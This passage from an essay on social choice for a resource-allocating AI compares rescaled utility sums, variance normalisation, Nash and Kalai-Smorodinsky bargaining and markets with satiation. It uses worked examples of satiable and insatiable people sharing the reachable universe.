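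On this scale w = 1, so Ana gets her 1%. She would get all she needed even if that were 60% of the stock, because total utility would be 1.4, compared with 1 if Ben had everything. With several satiable people, maximizing the sum looks neutral but gives strict priority to whoever needs the least to be satisfied. If Carla needs 50% and Dan needs 60%, then Ana gets 1%, Carla gets 50%, Dan gets the remaining 49%, and Ben gets nothing.

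Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, defend the same rule with a different axiom. The axiom requires society to be indifferent between two prospects when two people have opposite, equally strong preferences between them and nobody else cares. They measure strength by differences on each person's scale from 0 to 1. By this measure, getting half of what she needs (0.5% of the stock) matters as much to Ana as getting half of the entire stock does to Ben, so society should be indifferent between the two.

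Karni and Weymark acknowledge that they are making an ethical judgment when they treat people as having equal capacities for well-being even if they don't. This deals with utility monsters by not counting their extra capacity. Shulman and Bostrom object that methods which give everyone an "equal say" based only on the structure of their preferences could give a thermostat as much weight as a psychologically complex mind, and that they leave out the feelings we normally use to judge how strong a desire is.

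Rescaling also has a practical purpose. Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, notes that if people report their own utilities and nobody rescales them, whoever reports the highest numbers for everything gets everything. A common range prevents this, but people can still lie about the shape of their utility. Suppose Ben and Cal, who both have linear utility, compete for the stock. If both are honest, every division gives the same total utility. If Ben pretends that 99% of the stock would satisfy him, each unit up to that point seems to be worth slightly more to him than to Cal, so maximizing the total gives Ben 99% and Cal 1%.

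Slight differences can be just as decisive when everyone is honest. The version of Ruth with a faint linear want for monuments has utility min(R/1,000, 1) + R/10¹². If she and Viktor share 10²⁰ units, and each person's utility is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, she still gets her first thousand units, because they are worth far more to her than to him. But those units take up about one hundred-millionth of her scale, so each further unit is worth very slightly less to her than to Viktor. He gets all the rest, and she ends up with about that same tiny fraction of what she could have gained.

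The protection that a common range gives Ana can also fail, for example when many people want the same thing. If Ben only cares that monuments exist, each monument counts once for him and once for everybody who agrees with him. With 101 such people, 1% of the stock is worth 1.01 to them together and 1 to Ana, so she gets nothing. If they each wanted a private shrine, their utilities wouldn't add up in this way. Someone who needs only one star out of 10²⁰ is safer than Ana, because they would lose it only if more than 10²⁰ people shared the same linear want. There won't be that many people for a very long time, unless someone can manufacture like-minded digital minds.

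The choice of worst outcome also matters. So far, Ana's worst outcome was getting nothing. Suppose the possible outcomes also include torture, and for her the gap between being tortured and having nothing is 999 times the gap between having nothing and being fully satisfied. Her entire want for resources then takes up only 0.1% of her scale. If Ben's worst outcome is still a stock without monuments, his 1% outweighs her 0.1% by ten to one, and Ana would lose her house because she fears torture so much, even though nobody proposed torturing her.

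### When the universe turns out to be larger

Karni and Weymark assume a finite list of outcomes, so everybody has a best one. Ben's preferences alone don't give him a best outcome, so it has to depend on the size of the stock. Moorhouse and MacAskill object to letting scales depend on the size of the stock because they find the consequences absurd. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the universe we could affect was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. If scales run up to the best feasible future, anyone who learned this should have cut the weight of unbounded views about value to less than a billionth of what it was, even for choices whose effects hadn't changed.

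The same thing happens to Ben. Suppose the stock is a hundred thousand units, so that Ana's 1% is a thousand units. On a scale from 0 to 1, a unit is worth 1/1,000 to her and 1/100,000 to Ben, so he needs 100 units to match one of hers. If astronomers find that the stock is a billion times larger, he needs 100 billion units.

This objection seems stronger for moral views than for people, because how much a given amount of happiness matters shouldn't depend on how much of the universe we discover. If Ben's say shrinks because the stock of resources is much larger, he may have no complaint, since the AI gives him nearly all of it. He has a better complaint when the choice concerns a fixed amount, such as whether to turn the Moon into monuments. His say over the Moon has shrunk a billionfold because getting distant galaxies counts as a feasible outcome, whether or not he ever gets them.

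One could instead keep the value of a unit to Ben at 1/100,000 when the stock grows. Ana would still get her thousand units, since each is worth a hundred times as much to her as to him. But the whole stock would now be worth a billion times as much to Ben as full satisfaction is to Ana, so he would win almost any choice that put all of it at risk. When the stock grows, a scale can either keep Ben's influence over the Moon constant or limit his influence over the whole stock, but not both.

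### Scaling by variance

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, raise another objection to equal ranges, that they depend only on the two ends of a scale. Their article is mainly about how one person should weigh moral theories she is unsure about, but the mathematics is the same for combining different people's utilities. In their example, Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family. If both theories have the same range, a lie is as bad on one as ten billion lives of agony are on the other, so she mustn't lie. This would hold even if her confidence in the ban were only 0.000001%.

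The ban has so much influence because nearly all options are at one end of its scale or the other, whereas most options differ only slightly on the utilitarian scale. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore propose equalising the variance, which measures how widely the utilities of all the options spread around their average. Equalising the standard deviation has the same effect, because the variance is its square.

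They support this with a geometrical argument. They treat a person's utilities for n options as the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. Someone indifferent between all the options lies on the line where the coordinates are equal, and has no influence on how the options rank when utilities are added. A person's influence grows with their distance from that line, which is proportional to the standard deviation of their utilities, so equal influence means equal variance. This assumes ordinary straight-line distance, and they concede that another measure of distance would lead back to equal ranges. They prefer variance partly because it also follows from a second argument, based on voting power, which requires that a little extra weight bring everyone the same expected benefit.

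To apply the method to Ana and Ben, we have to decide which options count and how likely each is. Suppose every division of the stock between them is equally likely. Ana is then fully satisfied in 99% of the options. On a scale from 0 to 1, her standard deviation is about 0.058, while Ben's is 0.289. Equalising the two makes Ana's move from nothing to full satisfaction count about five times as much as Ben's move from nothing to the whole stock, which favours her even more than equal ranges do.

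With a different spread of options, the result reverses:

| Assumed options | Ana's standard deviation | Ben's standard deviation | Ben's full range compared with Ana's | Ana gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every division equally likely | 0.058 | 0.289 | 0.2 times | 1% |
| Ana's share is between 0% and 2%, and Ben has the rest | 0.323 | 0.006 | 56 times | 1% |
| Ana is satisfied in half the options; Ben has the whole stock in one in a million and nothing in the others | 0.5 | 0.001 | 500 times | Nothing |

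In the second row, Ben's full range counts for far more than Ana's, but the factor is below the 100 he would need to take her share. As long as every option divides the whole stock between the two of them, moving some of it from one to the other changes Ana's utility by at most 100 times as much as it changes Ben's. Her standard deviation therefore can't exceed 100 times his, so he can at best tie with her. The third row includes options in which neither of them has the resources. These options are realistic, since nearly all the ways of using a galaxy involve hardly any monuments. But most of them don't involve a house for Ana either, and which of the two gets the larger boost depends on whether we count those options.

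Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would use the probabilities that a decision-maker gave to the options before seeing any evidence, so that the scales don't change as she learns. People may disagree about these starting probabilities. They reply that combining people's preferences under uncertainty requires one fixed set of probabilities anyway. Even if so, someone would have to choose that set for an AI acting for a whole population, and the choice could decide between Ana and Ben even if it made no mention of them.

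Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that any statistical method of rescaling utilities can produce a cyclic ranking if it is reapplied for each decision using only the options at hand. For example, one method rescales everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1. If there are only two options, everyone who isn't indifferent has one at 0 and the other at 1, so adding the utilities is just a majority vote. If one person ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

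Gustafsson raises a related problem in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*. When a person is unsure which moral theory is right, variance scaling can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every theory they are considering. If the same can happen when combining people's preferences, an AI could make a series of decisions that left everybody worse off, even though each decision gave everyone an equal say.

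### A person who wants exactly one thing

Cederborg's *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* describes a person for whom variance scaling fails much worse. This person, also called Bob, puts one option at the top of his scale and every other option at the bottom. In Cederborg's version, the AI has to choose what kind of AI should succeed it, and Bob accepts only the exact design he has in mind.

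If there are N equally likely options, the standard deviation of Bob's utilities is about 1/√N, so rescaling makes his favourite worth about √N units more than any other option. For an ordinary person whose utilities are spread evenly between worst and best, the best option is worth about 3.5 units more than the worst. Suppose eight billion such people all agree that Bob's favourite is the worst option and that another is the best. Together they prefer that other option by about 28 billion units. Bob's preference outweighs theirs once N exceeds roughly 8 × 10²⁰, and seventy yes-or-no choices about an AI's design produce more options than that.

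Cederborg points out that two similar methods proposed by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues have the same flaw. One equalises people's average distance from their median option, and under it thirty-five yes-or-no choices would be enough. But with equal ranges, Bob gets no more than anybody else.

Strictly speaking, Bob is satiable, because a single outcome gives him everything he wants. He is powerful because he regards nearly all the options as equally bad. Ana benefits in a similar way in the first row of the table, because she regards nearly all the options as equally good. Variance scaling gives more weight to people who care about rare differences, whether or not their wants have a limit.

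Cederborg notes that this matters less when one person is weighing moral theories, because that person considers far fewer actions. One could also try to protect an AI from Bob by grouping similar designs together, so that his exact design no longer counted as a separate option. But then someone would have to decide which differences were too small to matter, and Bob would object that those differences do matter.

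### A safe future or an ambitious one

Moorhouse and MacAskill show how much the choice of scale can matter for decisions about the whole future. They consider a person who divides her confidence equally among three utilitarian views. The first puts no limit on how good or bad the future can be, and the second limits both. The third limits only how good it can be, so its worst feasible future is 10,000 times as bad as its best is good.

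She has a safe option and an ambitious one. The safe option has a 90% chance of a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people live free and wonderfully happy lives in our solar system, a 5% chance of a near-best future, and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious option has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction, and a 10% chance of dystopia. The common-sense utopia is 80% as good as the best feasible future on both bounded views, but only 0.01% as good on the unbounded view.

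If we set extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 for each view, and take a near-best future as the best and dystopia as the worst, the expected values are:

| View | Safe option | Ambitious option |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Bounded above and below | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| Bounded above only | 0.77 | −999 |

The average is 0.53 for the safe option and about −333 for the ambitious one, so averaging strongly favors the safe option. The ambitious option looks far worse than extinction, almost entirely because of how bad dystopia is under one view.

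Another way to set the scales is to use judgments that pairs of views share. The unbounded view and the view bounded only above both treat bad things linearly, so Moorhouse and MacAskill suppose that both assign the same value to the worst future. That makes the best future worth 10,000 on the unbounded view. The two bounded views value good futures in the same way, so the best future stays at 1 for both. The safe option now averages about 167 and the ambitious one about 1,667. Changing only the scales has turned the ambitious option from a disaster into one ten times as good as the safe option. When Moorhouse and MacAskill equalise variances instead, the safe option comes out slightly ahead.

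If we replace the three views with three people, two of them prefer the safe option under every scaling, but the third can still outweigh them. Moorhouse and MacAskill believe that the most plausible scaling methods, whether statistical or not, give unbounded views more weight than bounded ones in choices between good futures. They reach this conclusion partly by ruling out scales that depend on the size of the universe. A developer who thought such scales treated people fairly could reasonably reject the conclusion, and would then build an AI that took fewer risks.

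### Tiny chances of vast outcomes

Someone with a linear view would prefer a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, to a guaranteed common-sense utopia. If everybody held that view, an AI that gambled on their behalf would at least be doing what they wanted. But if the AI maximizes the sum of everyone's utilities, one person with that view can be enough to make it gamble for everyone.

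Suppose eight billion people are like Ana, and full satisfaction is worth 1 to each of them. Each star is worth 1 to Ben. The AI can satisfy all eight billion for certain and give Ben nothing, for a total of 8 × 10⁹. Or it can take a gamble that has a one-in-a-million chance of getting Ben 10²⁰ stars and otherwise gives nobody anything. The gamble's expected total is 10¹⁴, which is 12,500 times as much.

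If we cut Ben's weight to a millionth of what it was, the AI chooses the certain outcome. But if the prize is then a thousand times larger, it gambles again. For any weight above zero, some prize is large enough to make the AI gamble. The number of reachable stars limits the prize if our physics is right, but an AI can't be completely certain that it is. So a stranger could get the AI to give up everybody's house by promising Ben enough monuments to outweigh its doubt that the stranger could deliver them.

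None of the Anas can do this, because no outcome is worth more than 1 to any of them, but their moderation doesn't protect them. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, makes the corresponding point about moral theories. If someone maximises expected value across all of them, a single unbounded theory with any weight can dominate the calculation, even if most of the theories are bounded.

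Rescaling Ben's utility can stop the gambling, but it may also leave his preferences with almost no influence. If his scale runs from 0 to 1 over everything that might be possible, a minute chance of a vastly larger stock pushes the utilities of all ordinary outcomes close to 0. Variance scaling has a similar problem. Suppose the possible stocks are 2, 4, 8 units and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, as in the St Petersburg game. The variance of Ben's utility is then infinite, and no positive weight can make it equal to Ana's. Baker accepts that statistical rescaling prevents tiny chances from dominating, but argues that it does so by making the method insensitive to how much is at stake, and he thinks this drawback outweighs the benefit.

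Uncertainty about Ben's weight can have the same effect as uncertainty about the stock. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 90% chance that w is 1 and a 10% chance that it is 10,000. The average is about 1,001, which is well over 100, so Ana gets nothing, although she would probably get her 1% if the AI knew the truth. The same beliefs give the opposite result if we hold Ben's unit fixed instead of Ana's, by setting the value of the whole stock to him at 1. Ana's satisfaction then has a 90% chance of being worth 1 and a 10% chance of being worth 1/10,000, for an average of about 0.9. Her 1% is worth 0.9 to her and 0.01 to Ben, so she gets it.

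The sum of utilities can be insatiable even in a population of people like Ana, if the AI is allowed to add more people. Each new person can contribute up to 1, so the total has no upper limit, and a large enough chance of creating vast numbers of satisfied people outweighs the satisfaction of those already here. Developers could avoid this by counting only people who already exist, but the AI would then give no weight to anyone born later.

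## Bargaining between satiable and insatiable people

Most of the problems with adding up people's utilities come from the need for a common scale. Bargaining solutions don't need one, because they compare each person's gain from a deal only with other gains that same person could get. But they do need a fallback outcome, which is what happens if no deal is reached. In a population of satiable and insatiable people, changing the fallback can move nearly all the resources from one group to the other.

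### The Nash solution

The older rule comes from Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). It covers every outcome the parties could agree on, including lotteries between outcomes, except those that leave someone worse off than the fallback. Each person's gain is her utility from the outcome minus her utility from the fallback. The rule selects the outcome for which the product of everyone's gains is largest.

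In Nash's example, Bill and Jack can swap objects but have no money. The deal that maximizes the product of their gains has Bill give Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of his utility and Jack gains 5 of his, so the product is 60. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, so maximizing the sum of their gains would leave it with Bill. The gains would then be 14 and 4, and the product would be only 56. The product is higher when Bill gives up the ball because this reduces his gain by a seventh but raises Jack's by a quarter.

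If we multiply all of Bill's utilities by 100, the two products become 6,000 and 5,600, so the same deal still has the larger product. If we add 100 to all of them, his fallback rises by 100 too, and his gains don't change. The Nash solution therefore depends only on preferences and the fallback. It would be the same even if Jack really gained far more satisfaction than Bill, which Harsanyi thought we could sometimes tell.

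Nash derived the rule from four conditions. No available outcome may be better for both parties than the one chosen. If their situations are symmetrical, they must gain equally. The choice must not depend on the zero and unit of each person's utility scale, which are arbitrary. If the parties would choose an outcome from a long list, they must also choose it from any shorter version of the list that includes it.

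To prove this, we can choose the scales so that the outcome with the largest product gives each person a gain of 1. No available outcome can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because a lottery with a small chance of that outcome, and otherwise a gain of 1 each, would have a product above 1. We can then add imaginary outcomes until the list is symmetrical, without letting any pair of gains add up to more than 2. On this longer list, the first two conditions require a gain of 1 each. Deleting the imaginary outcomes can't change the choice, so it must be the same on the real list.

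Nash meant his bargaining rule to predict what rational bargainers would agree on, but one can also use such a rule to advise an arbitrator (Kıbrıs 2008, *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*). An AI that divides resources for a population is an arbitrator, so the rule's conditions have to be fair as well as realistic.

In the earlier dispute over paperclips and staples, the Nash solution can rank a coin toss above either certain outcome, which no weighted sum could do. The toss gives both agents a gain of 0.2 over fighting, while either certain outcome would leave one of them worse off than if they fought.

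### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

Nash's last condition means that a person can end up worse off when their opportunities improve. Suppose Cal and Dee have a compromise that gives each of them 75% of the most they could get, and their only other options give everything to one of them. Then a new option becomes available that gives Cal 100% and Dee 70%. Whatever level of satisfaction Cal insists on, Dee can now get at least as much as before. But the Nash solution is now the new option, because 1 × 0.70 is more than 0.75 × 0.75, so Dee drops from 75% to 70%.

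In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proposed a rule that avoids this. The rule expresses each person's gain as a fraction of the largest gain they could get from any deal that leaves nobody below the fallback, then chooses the best outcome at which all the fractions are equal. Each fraction compares two gains on the same person's utility scale, so the scale's zero and unit again make no difference. Cal and Dee would each get 77% of their largest possible gain, through a lottery between the new option and Dee's favourite.

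With more than two people, equal fractions can be wasteful. Suppose two people disagree about whether to carve up the Moon, so the best they can both get is a coin toss. A third wants a distant star that neither of them cares about. Equal fractions would give the third person only a 50% chance of the star. Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, extended the rule to larger groups without this waste. His version raises the lowest fraction as far as possible, then the next lowest, and so on, so the third person gets the star.

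The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both tend to give fewer resources to people whose utility levels off. In an example from Kıbrıs, a country that wants to join the European Union bargains over the tariff it will charge on the Union's goods. The tariff t lies between 0 and 1, the Union's utility is 1 − t, and both sides get zero utility if they fail to agree. If the country's utility is t, both solutions set the tariff at 0.5. If its utility is √t, the Nash solution sets the tariff at 0.33 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution sets it at 0.38. Someone whose utility levels off may not mind a smaller share if it still gives her most of what she wants.

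### A thousand people

A population might contain 990 people like Ruth, each fully satisfied by a millionth of the resources, and ten like Viktor. The ten all have linear utility but different aims. One wants monuments, another wants shrines to himself, and another wants to create happy beings. None of the ten values what the others would create. If the 1,000 people can't agree, everybody gets nothing.

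If all thousand people had linear preferences, the product of their gains would be largest when each got 0.1% of the resources. The 990 satiable people need only a thousandth of that share each, and getting more doesn't raise their gains. The Nash solution therefore satisfies all of them, which takes 0.099% of the resources in total, and divides the rest equally among the ten linear people, who get 9.99% each.

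Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, the largest possible gain is a full house, so to speak, for each of the 990 and the entire stock for each of the ten. If everyone gets the fraction f, then

990 × f/1,000,000 + 10f = 1,

so f is just under 10%. The 990 get a tenth of what they want. Satisfying them completely would take another 0.089% of the resources, which would lower each of the ten from 9.999% to 9.990%. Imai's refinement can't help here, because every extra unit for one of the 990 still has to come from one of the ten.

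Maximizing the sum of utilities, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, also satisfies the 990. But it doesn't determine how the ten divide the remainder, since their utilities add up to 0.99901 under any division, including one that gives all of it to one person.

| Rule, with a fallback of nothing | Satisfaction of each of the 990 | Resources used by the 990 | Each of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 100% | 0.099% | 9.990% |
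| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 9.999% | 0.0099% | 9.999% |
| Sum on a scale from 0 to 1 | 100% | 0.099% | Any division of 99.901% |

The Kalai–Smorodinsky result does not depend on scarcity. Suppose each of the 990 needs a thousand units and the stock is 100,000. The Nash solution gives everyone a hundred units, so the 990 get a tenth of what they need, while Kalai–Smorodinsky gives them a twentieth. If the stock grows to a million units, all 990 get everything they need under Nash. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky they never get more than a tenth, however large the stock becomes, because the most that each of the other ten could get grows with it.

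The limit is a tenth because the ten linear people have different aims. Whether Ruth gets her house therefore depends on whether Viktor and the other nine agree about monuments. If all ten wanted the same monuments and didn't care who owned them, everyone could get 99.9% of their largest gain.

One could defend the rule by comparing it to bankruptcy. *The Bankruptcy Problem* (Dagan and Volij 1993) derives old rules for dividing a bankrupt's estate from bargaining solutions, and the calculations here have the same form, with satiation points in place of debts. If an estate of 100 faces claims of 20 and 100, the Nash solution gives equal amounts until a claim is met, so the creditors get 20 and 80. Kalai–Smorodinsky divides the estate in proportion to the claims, so they get 16.7 and 83.3. Proportional division seems fair among creditors, since a small creditor has no obvious right to full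 payment before a large one, but creditors have claims because they lent something. Viktor's claim to the whole universe is only that he would like to have it, and it is hard to see why wanting more should entitle him to more when that leaves less for people who want a house.

### When the majority has no satiation point

The Nash result is less simple if the 990 have diminishing returns instead of a definite satiation point. With a fallback of nothing, the Nash solution gives each person a share of resources proportional to the percentage by which her gain would rise if she had 1% more. For someone with linear utility, that percentage is always 1. For someone with log utility who has far more than she started with, it may be only 0.05.

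The table shows what happens when the 990 have the utility functions defined earlier and the other ten still have linear utility. R is a share of the stock. The third column compares what each of the 990 gets with what the whole stock would give her.

| Utility of each of the 990 | Resources held by the 990 | Satisfaction of each of the 990 | Each of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satiation point at a millionth of the stock | 0.1% | 100% | 9.99% |
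| R/(R + k), with k a ten-millionth of the stock | 9.4% | 99.9% | 9.1% |
| log R, starting from a trillionth of the stock | 83% | 74% | 1.7% |
| R, with different aims | 99% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

In the third row, each linear person gets about twenty times as much as each log person, but the log people are so numerous that they still hold most of the stock. This case is relevant because the happiness surveys fit a logarithmic curve roughly as well as one with a ceiling, though no survey can show what shape preferences take over very large amounts. If most people's preferences were logarithmic there too, Nash bargaining would not give nearly everything to the linear 1%.

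Log people do much worse under Kalai–Smorodinsky. For someone who starts with a trillionth of the stock, owning all of it would be a trillionfold increase. On a logarithmic scale, a tenth of that gain is only a sixteenfold increase. The 990 would each end up with sixteen trillionths of the stock, and the ten would share practically everything else.

### Changing the fallback

So far, we have assumed that everyone gets nothing if there is no deal. Suppose instead that each of the thousand people would get an equal share, 0.1% of the stock. This looks like a more egalitarian starting point, and the share is a thousand times what each of the 990 needs.

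They are therefore satisfied before bargaining starts, and no deal can improve their position. Taken literally, neither solution selects an outcome. The product of the gains is zero under every deal because 990 of its factors are zero, and these people's fractions under Kalai–Smorodinsky are zero divided by zero. Nash considered only cases in which both parties could gain, and Kıbrıs calls the other cases degenerate and sets them aside.

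The natural repair is to let the ten bargain among themselves, on the condition that nobody else ends up below the fallback. The 990 can together give up 98.9% of the stock and still be fully satisfied. Because the ten start with equal shares and have linear utility, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both divide this surplus equally, and each of the ten again ends up with 9.99%. The Nash outcome is the same as before, but under Kalai–Smorodinsky the 990 now get all of what they want instead of a tenth of it, because the fallback protects them.

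An unequal fallback leads to an unequal division among the ten. Suppose one of them already owns half the stock, and the other half would go to waste without a deal. The Nash solution still satisfies the 990, but it adds equal gains to whatever each of the ten had at the start, so the owner ends up with 55% and the other nine get 5% each. Existing ownership is the most obvious candidate for a real fallback, so an arbitrator who doesn't want to endorse it has to defend some other starting point.

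Even a very faint further want can prevent a deal. If each of the 990 has a slight linear want for something of her own, as Ruth might for more monuments, then one more unit is worth something to each of the thousand people even after everyone has an equal share. Any unit one person gains has to come from another, so no trade is possible and everyone keeps 0.1%. The ten get a hundredth of what they would have got without that want. This holds however faint the want is, because the people who have it lose something by giving up their units and the ten have nothing to offer in return.

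### Bargaining before and after people become rich

Forethought notes that the timing of a bargain also matters. If people with quasilinear preferences bargained now, they might get most of what they want from goods whose value to them levels off quickly. Once they are very rich, they already have those goods, and their remaining wants are linear and much harder to satisfy.

We can check this with the version of Ruth whose utility is min(R/1,000, 1) + R/10¹², where R is now a number of units. Suppose 990 people have that utility, each with a different faint want, and the stock is 10¹² units. If everyone bargains with a fallback of nothing, the Nash solution gives each of the 990 a thousand units and each of the ten about 10% of the stock. If they divide the stock equally before bargaining, everyone keeps their equal share of 0.1%, or a billion units. The 990 have almost the same utility either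 way, 1.000 in the first case and 1.001 in the second, but each of the ten gets a hundred times as much in the first case.

But early bargaining doesn't always have this effect. With a stock of 10²⁰ units, the faint want is worth far more in total than the house, and the Nash solution gives everyone very nearly 0.1% even when the fallback is nothing. The change begins at about 10¹³ units, where the whole stock is worth roughly ten times as much to Ruth as full satisfaction of her ordinary wants. So Forethought's remark is right when the parties bargain over a moderately large stock, or when they don't yet have wants of this kind. It doesn't hold when they have such wants and are bargaining over all the reachable stars, because being poor at the time doesn't make them easy to satisfy.

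An early deal would also have to last. Once Ruth had her thousand units, she would want to reopen it, because her faint want would be the only one still unmet. Forethought expects superintelligence to make iron-clad contracts possible, which would solve the problem of enforcing the deal. It would not settle whether people should be able to bind themselves so tightly before they know what wealth will make them want.

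### Markets with satiated traders

In the original population of a thousand, without the faint wants, we can't avoid choosing a bargaining rule by giving everyone an equal share and letting them trade, because no price makes the amount people want equal to the amount there is. The 990 want to keep only a millionth of the stock each. At any positive price, each of the ten can afford only the 0.1% he already has, so 98.9% of the stock goes unsold. At a price of zero, each of the ten wants everything.

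*Values of Markets with Satiation or Fixed Prices* (Dreze and Aumann, 1986) explains the general problem, which is that a satiated trader may be able to buy everything she wants and still have money left. Total spending is then less than the value of the goods on offer, whatever the prices. Local non-satiation would rule this out.

It can happen even when everybody has something worth trading. Braverman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger core results with multidimensional prices*, reproduce an example by Hylland and Zeckhauser with three traders and two kinds of goods, which can be pictured as one seaside plot of land and two inland plots. Each trader must end up with one plot, and starts with a ticket giving a one-third chance of the seaside plot and a two-thirds chance of an inland one. Two of the traders value the seaside plot at 2 and an inland plot at 1. The third values an inland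 plot at 1 and the seaside plot at 0.

The sensible outcome is for the third trader to take an inland plot for certain and the other two to toss a coin for the sea, but no prices lead to it. If the seaside plot costs no more than an inland one, the other two both want to get it for certain. If it costs $3 more, the third trader can sell her ticket, buy an inland plot and have $1 left, which she has no use for. Each of the others needs another 50 cents to raise their chance of the sea from a third to a half. If the price difference is larger or smaller, these amounts change in proportion, so the third trader's leftover money always equals the total that the other two lack.

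Dreze and Aumann's remedy is to pay out the unspent money as dividends. Each trader can then spend the value of what she owns plus her dividend. If the two who want the sea get 50 cents each, the market clears. *Constrained Pseudo-market Equilibrium* (2019) reaches the same assignment of plots by making each trader's income partly a fixed allowance and partly the value of her ticket. In this example, any positive weight on the allowance is enough.

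However, the choice of who gets the dividends can determine almost everything. Dreze and Aumann point out that for every efficient allocation, there is some system of prices and dividends that supports it. In the population of a thousand, paying the entire dividend to Viktor would give him nearly the whole stock. To narrow the choice, they use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that credits each person with what she adds, on average, to groups of other people. They prove that in a market with many traders, each individually insignificant, the resulting dividends depend on which trades a person can make but not on her utility. Someone who can make more trades gets a larger dividend.

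If we apply this to a large population in which 1% are linear and everyone starts with an equal share, everyone can make the same trades, so the dividends are equal too. The satiated 99% don't spend theirs, while each linear person spends hers and ends up with about a hundred times an equal share. With a thousand people, the dividend would be 9.89% of the stock and each linear person's final share would be 9.99%, as under Nash. This is a rather good argument for dividing the surplus equally among the linear people, because it doesn't require comparing anyone's utility.

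*The core of an economy with satiation* (2005) gives some further support for dividends by showing that, in a sufficiently large economy, they produce exactly the allocations that no group would reject, under a suitable definition of rejecting. But ordinary dividends don't always produce an equilibrium, because some traders may own nothing that has a positive price. Braverman and colleagues deal with this by using several currencies, each infinitely more valuable than the next. People with none of the first currency can still trade among themselves in a later one. An equilibrium then always exists in the kind of market Braverman and colleagues study, where people trade chances of getting one item each.

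With the faint wants, the market has an equilibrium without dividends, in which everybody spends their whole budget on what they already own and nobody trades.

### Trade between moral views

People can also trade because they disagree about what is good. In an example from Forethought, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about littering, so Bob starts to recycle and Annie stops littering. Each gives up something minor for something that matters more to them, and both think the world is better for it.

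Such a trade could be very valuable between people with satiable values and people with linear ones. Forethought imagines a majority who think a common-sense utopia achieves most of the possible value, and a smaller group of total utilitarians. The majority could have the Milky Way, and the utilitarians could have all the other galaxies within reach. The utilitarians would give up one galaxy in 20 billion, and the majority would lose almost nothing by its own standard.

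This would work even if the utilitarians started with very little. Suppose they own 1% of every galaxy. They could offer the majority their 1% of the Milky Way in return for 99% of everything else, equivalent to 19.8 billion galaxies. The trade is very lopsided by ordinary commercial standards, but it leaves the majority better off. The common-sense majority could also ask for concessions that require the utilitarians to give up little. Forethought notes a similar possibility, in which a minority who care about the welfare of digital minds could pay an otherwise indifferent majority to improve it, if this can be done cheaply.

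Forethought lists several other reasons to trade that would remain in a technologically advanced society. Some groups may want habitable planets and others beautiful regions of space. Some may care about the solar system in particular, or want their share sooner. Groups may also differ in their attitudes to risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. Someone who wants one star would gladly swap the galaxy for a star she is sure to get, and someone with linear utility would accept.

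Two people with linear views usually have much less to offer each other. Suppose one values only monuments, the other values only shrines, and both can use any material equally well. Each then values every unit of material equally, wherever it is. If each starts with half the stock, any trade that gives one of them more leaves the other with less, so no trade benefits both.

Two groups can do better than splitting resources if a single use serves both. Forethought's example is a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise, which might please people who value only bliss as well as people who mainly value wisdom. Suppose this society achieves 80% as much bliss as one designed only for bliss, and 70% as much wisdom as one designed only for wisdom. Both groups would prefer it to splitting the resources equally and getting 50% each. If it achieved only 40% of each, they would rather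 split. With ten views that hold equal shares, a compromise only has to achieve more than 10% of what each view could get from all the resources, but it has to do so for all ten at once.

Forethought doubts that many such compromises exist between people with linear views, because the most efficient way to produce what each person values is probably very specific. People with similar views may even have less to trade. If Annie and Bob both care about worship but worship different gods, no ceremony serves both. Either of them could probably trade more with Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment.

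So the gains from trade are largest where one side is easy to satisfy, and this part of Forethought's optimism seems well founded. This supports Forethought's recommendation to give satiable views their small share early and securely. Trade offers little to someone with a linear view who must share the universe with other linear views. For that person, the share each view holds before trading matters most, and reflection or wealth may increase the number of competitors.

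### Should one percent direct nearly everything?

In the original population, the Nash solution leaves ten people in charge of 99.9% of the resources. The case for allowing this is that the other 990 would leave almost all of their equal shares unused, so keeping the shares equal would deprive the ten of a great deal and benefit no one. The division also passes a standard test of fairness called envy-freeness, which requires that nobody prefer another person's share to their own. Ruth has a house and Viktor has a tenth of the universe, but she wouldn't gain anything by swapping. If the surplus came from equal dividends, Viktor also got no better terms than she did.

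Still, this argument relies on measuring people's interests only by their utility from resources. As Kıbrıs notes, critics have long objected that bargaining theory treats two situations as the same whenever they offer the same possible utilities, even if they differ in other ways. The Nash solution takes no account of the fact that ten people own nearly everything, unless someone's utility function includes it.

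Ruth's satisfaction should probably also depend on how much power other people have, because she wanted some security that her family's good life would last. Ten people who control 99.9% of the resources could take the rest whenever they liked, and a promise not to would protect the other 990 only as far as it could be enforced. If the 990 understood this, they would have a reason to object. The formula u(R) left this out because it makes Ruth's satisfaction depend only on her own resources.

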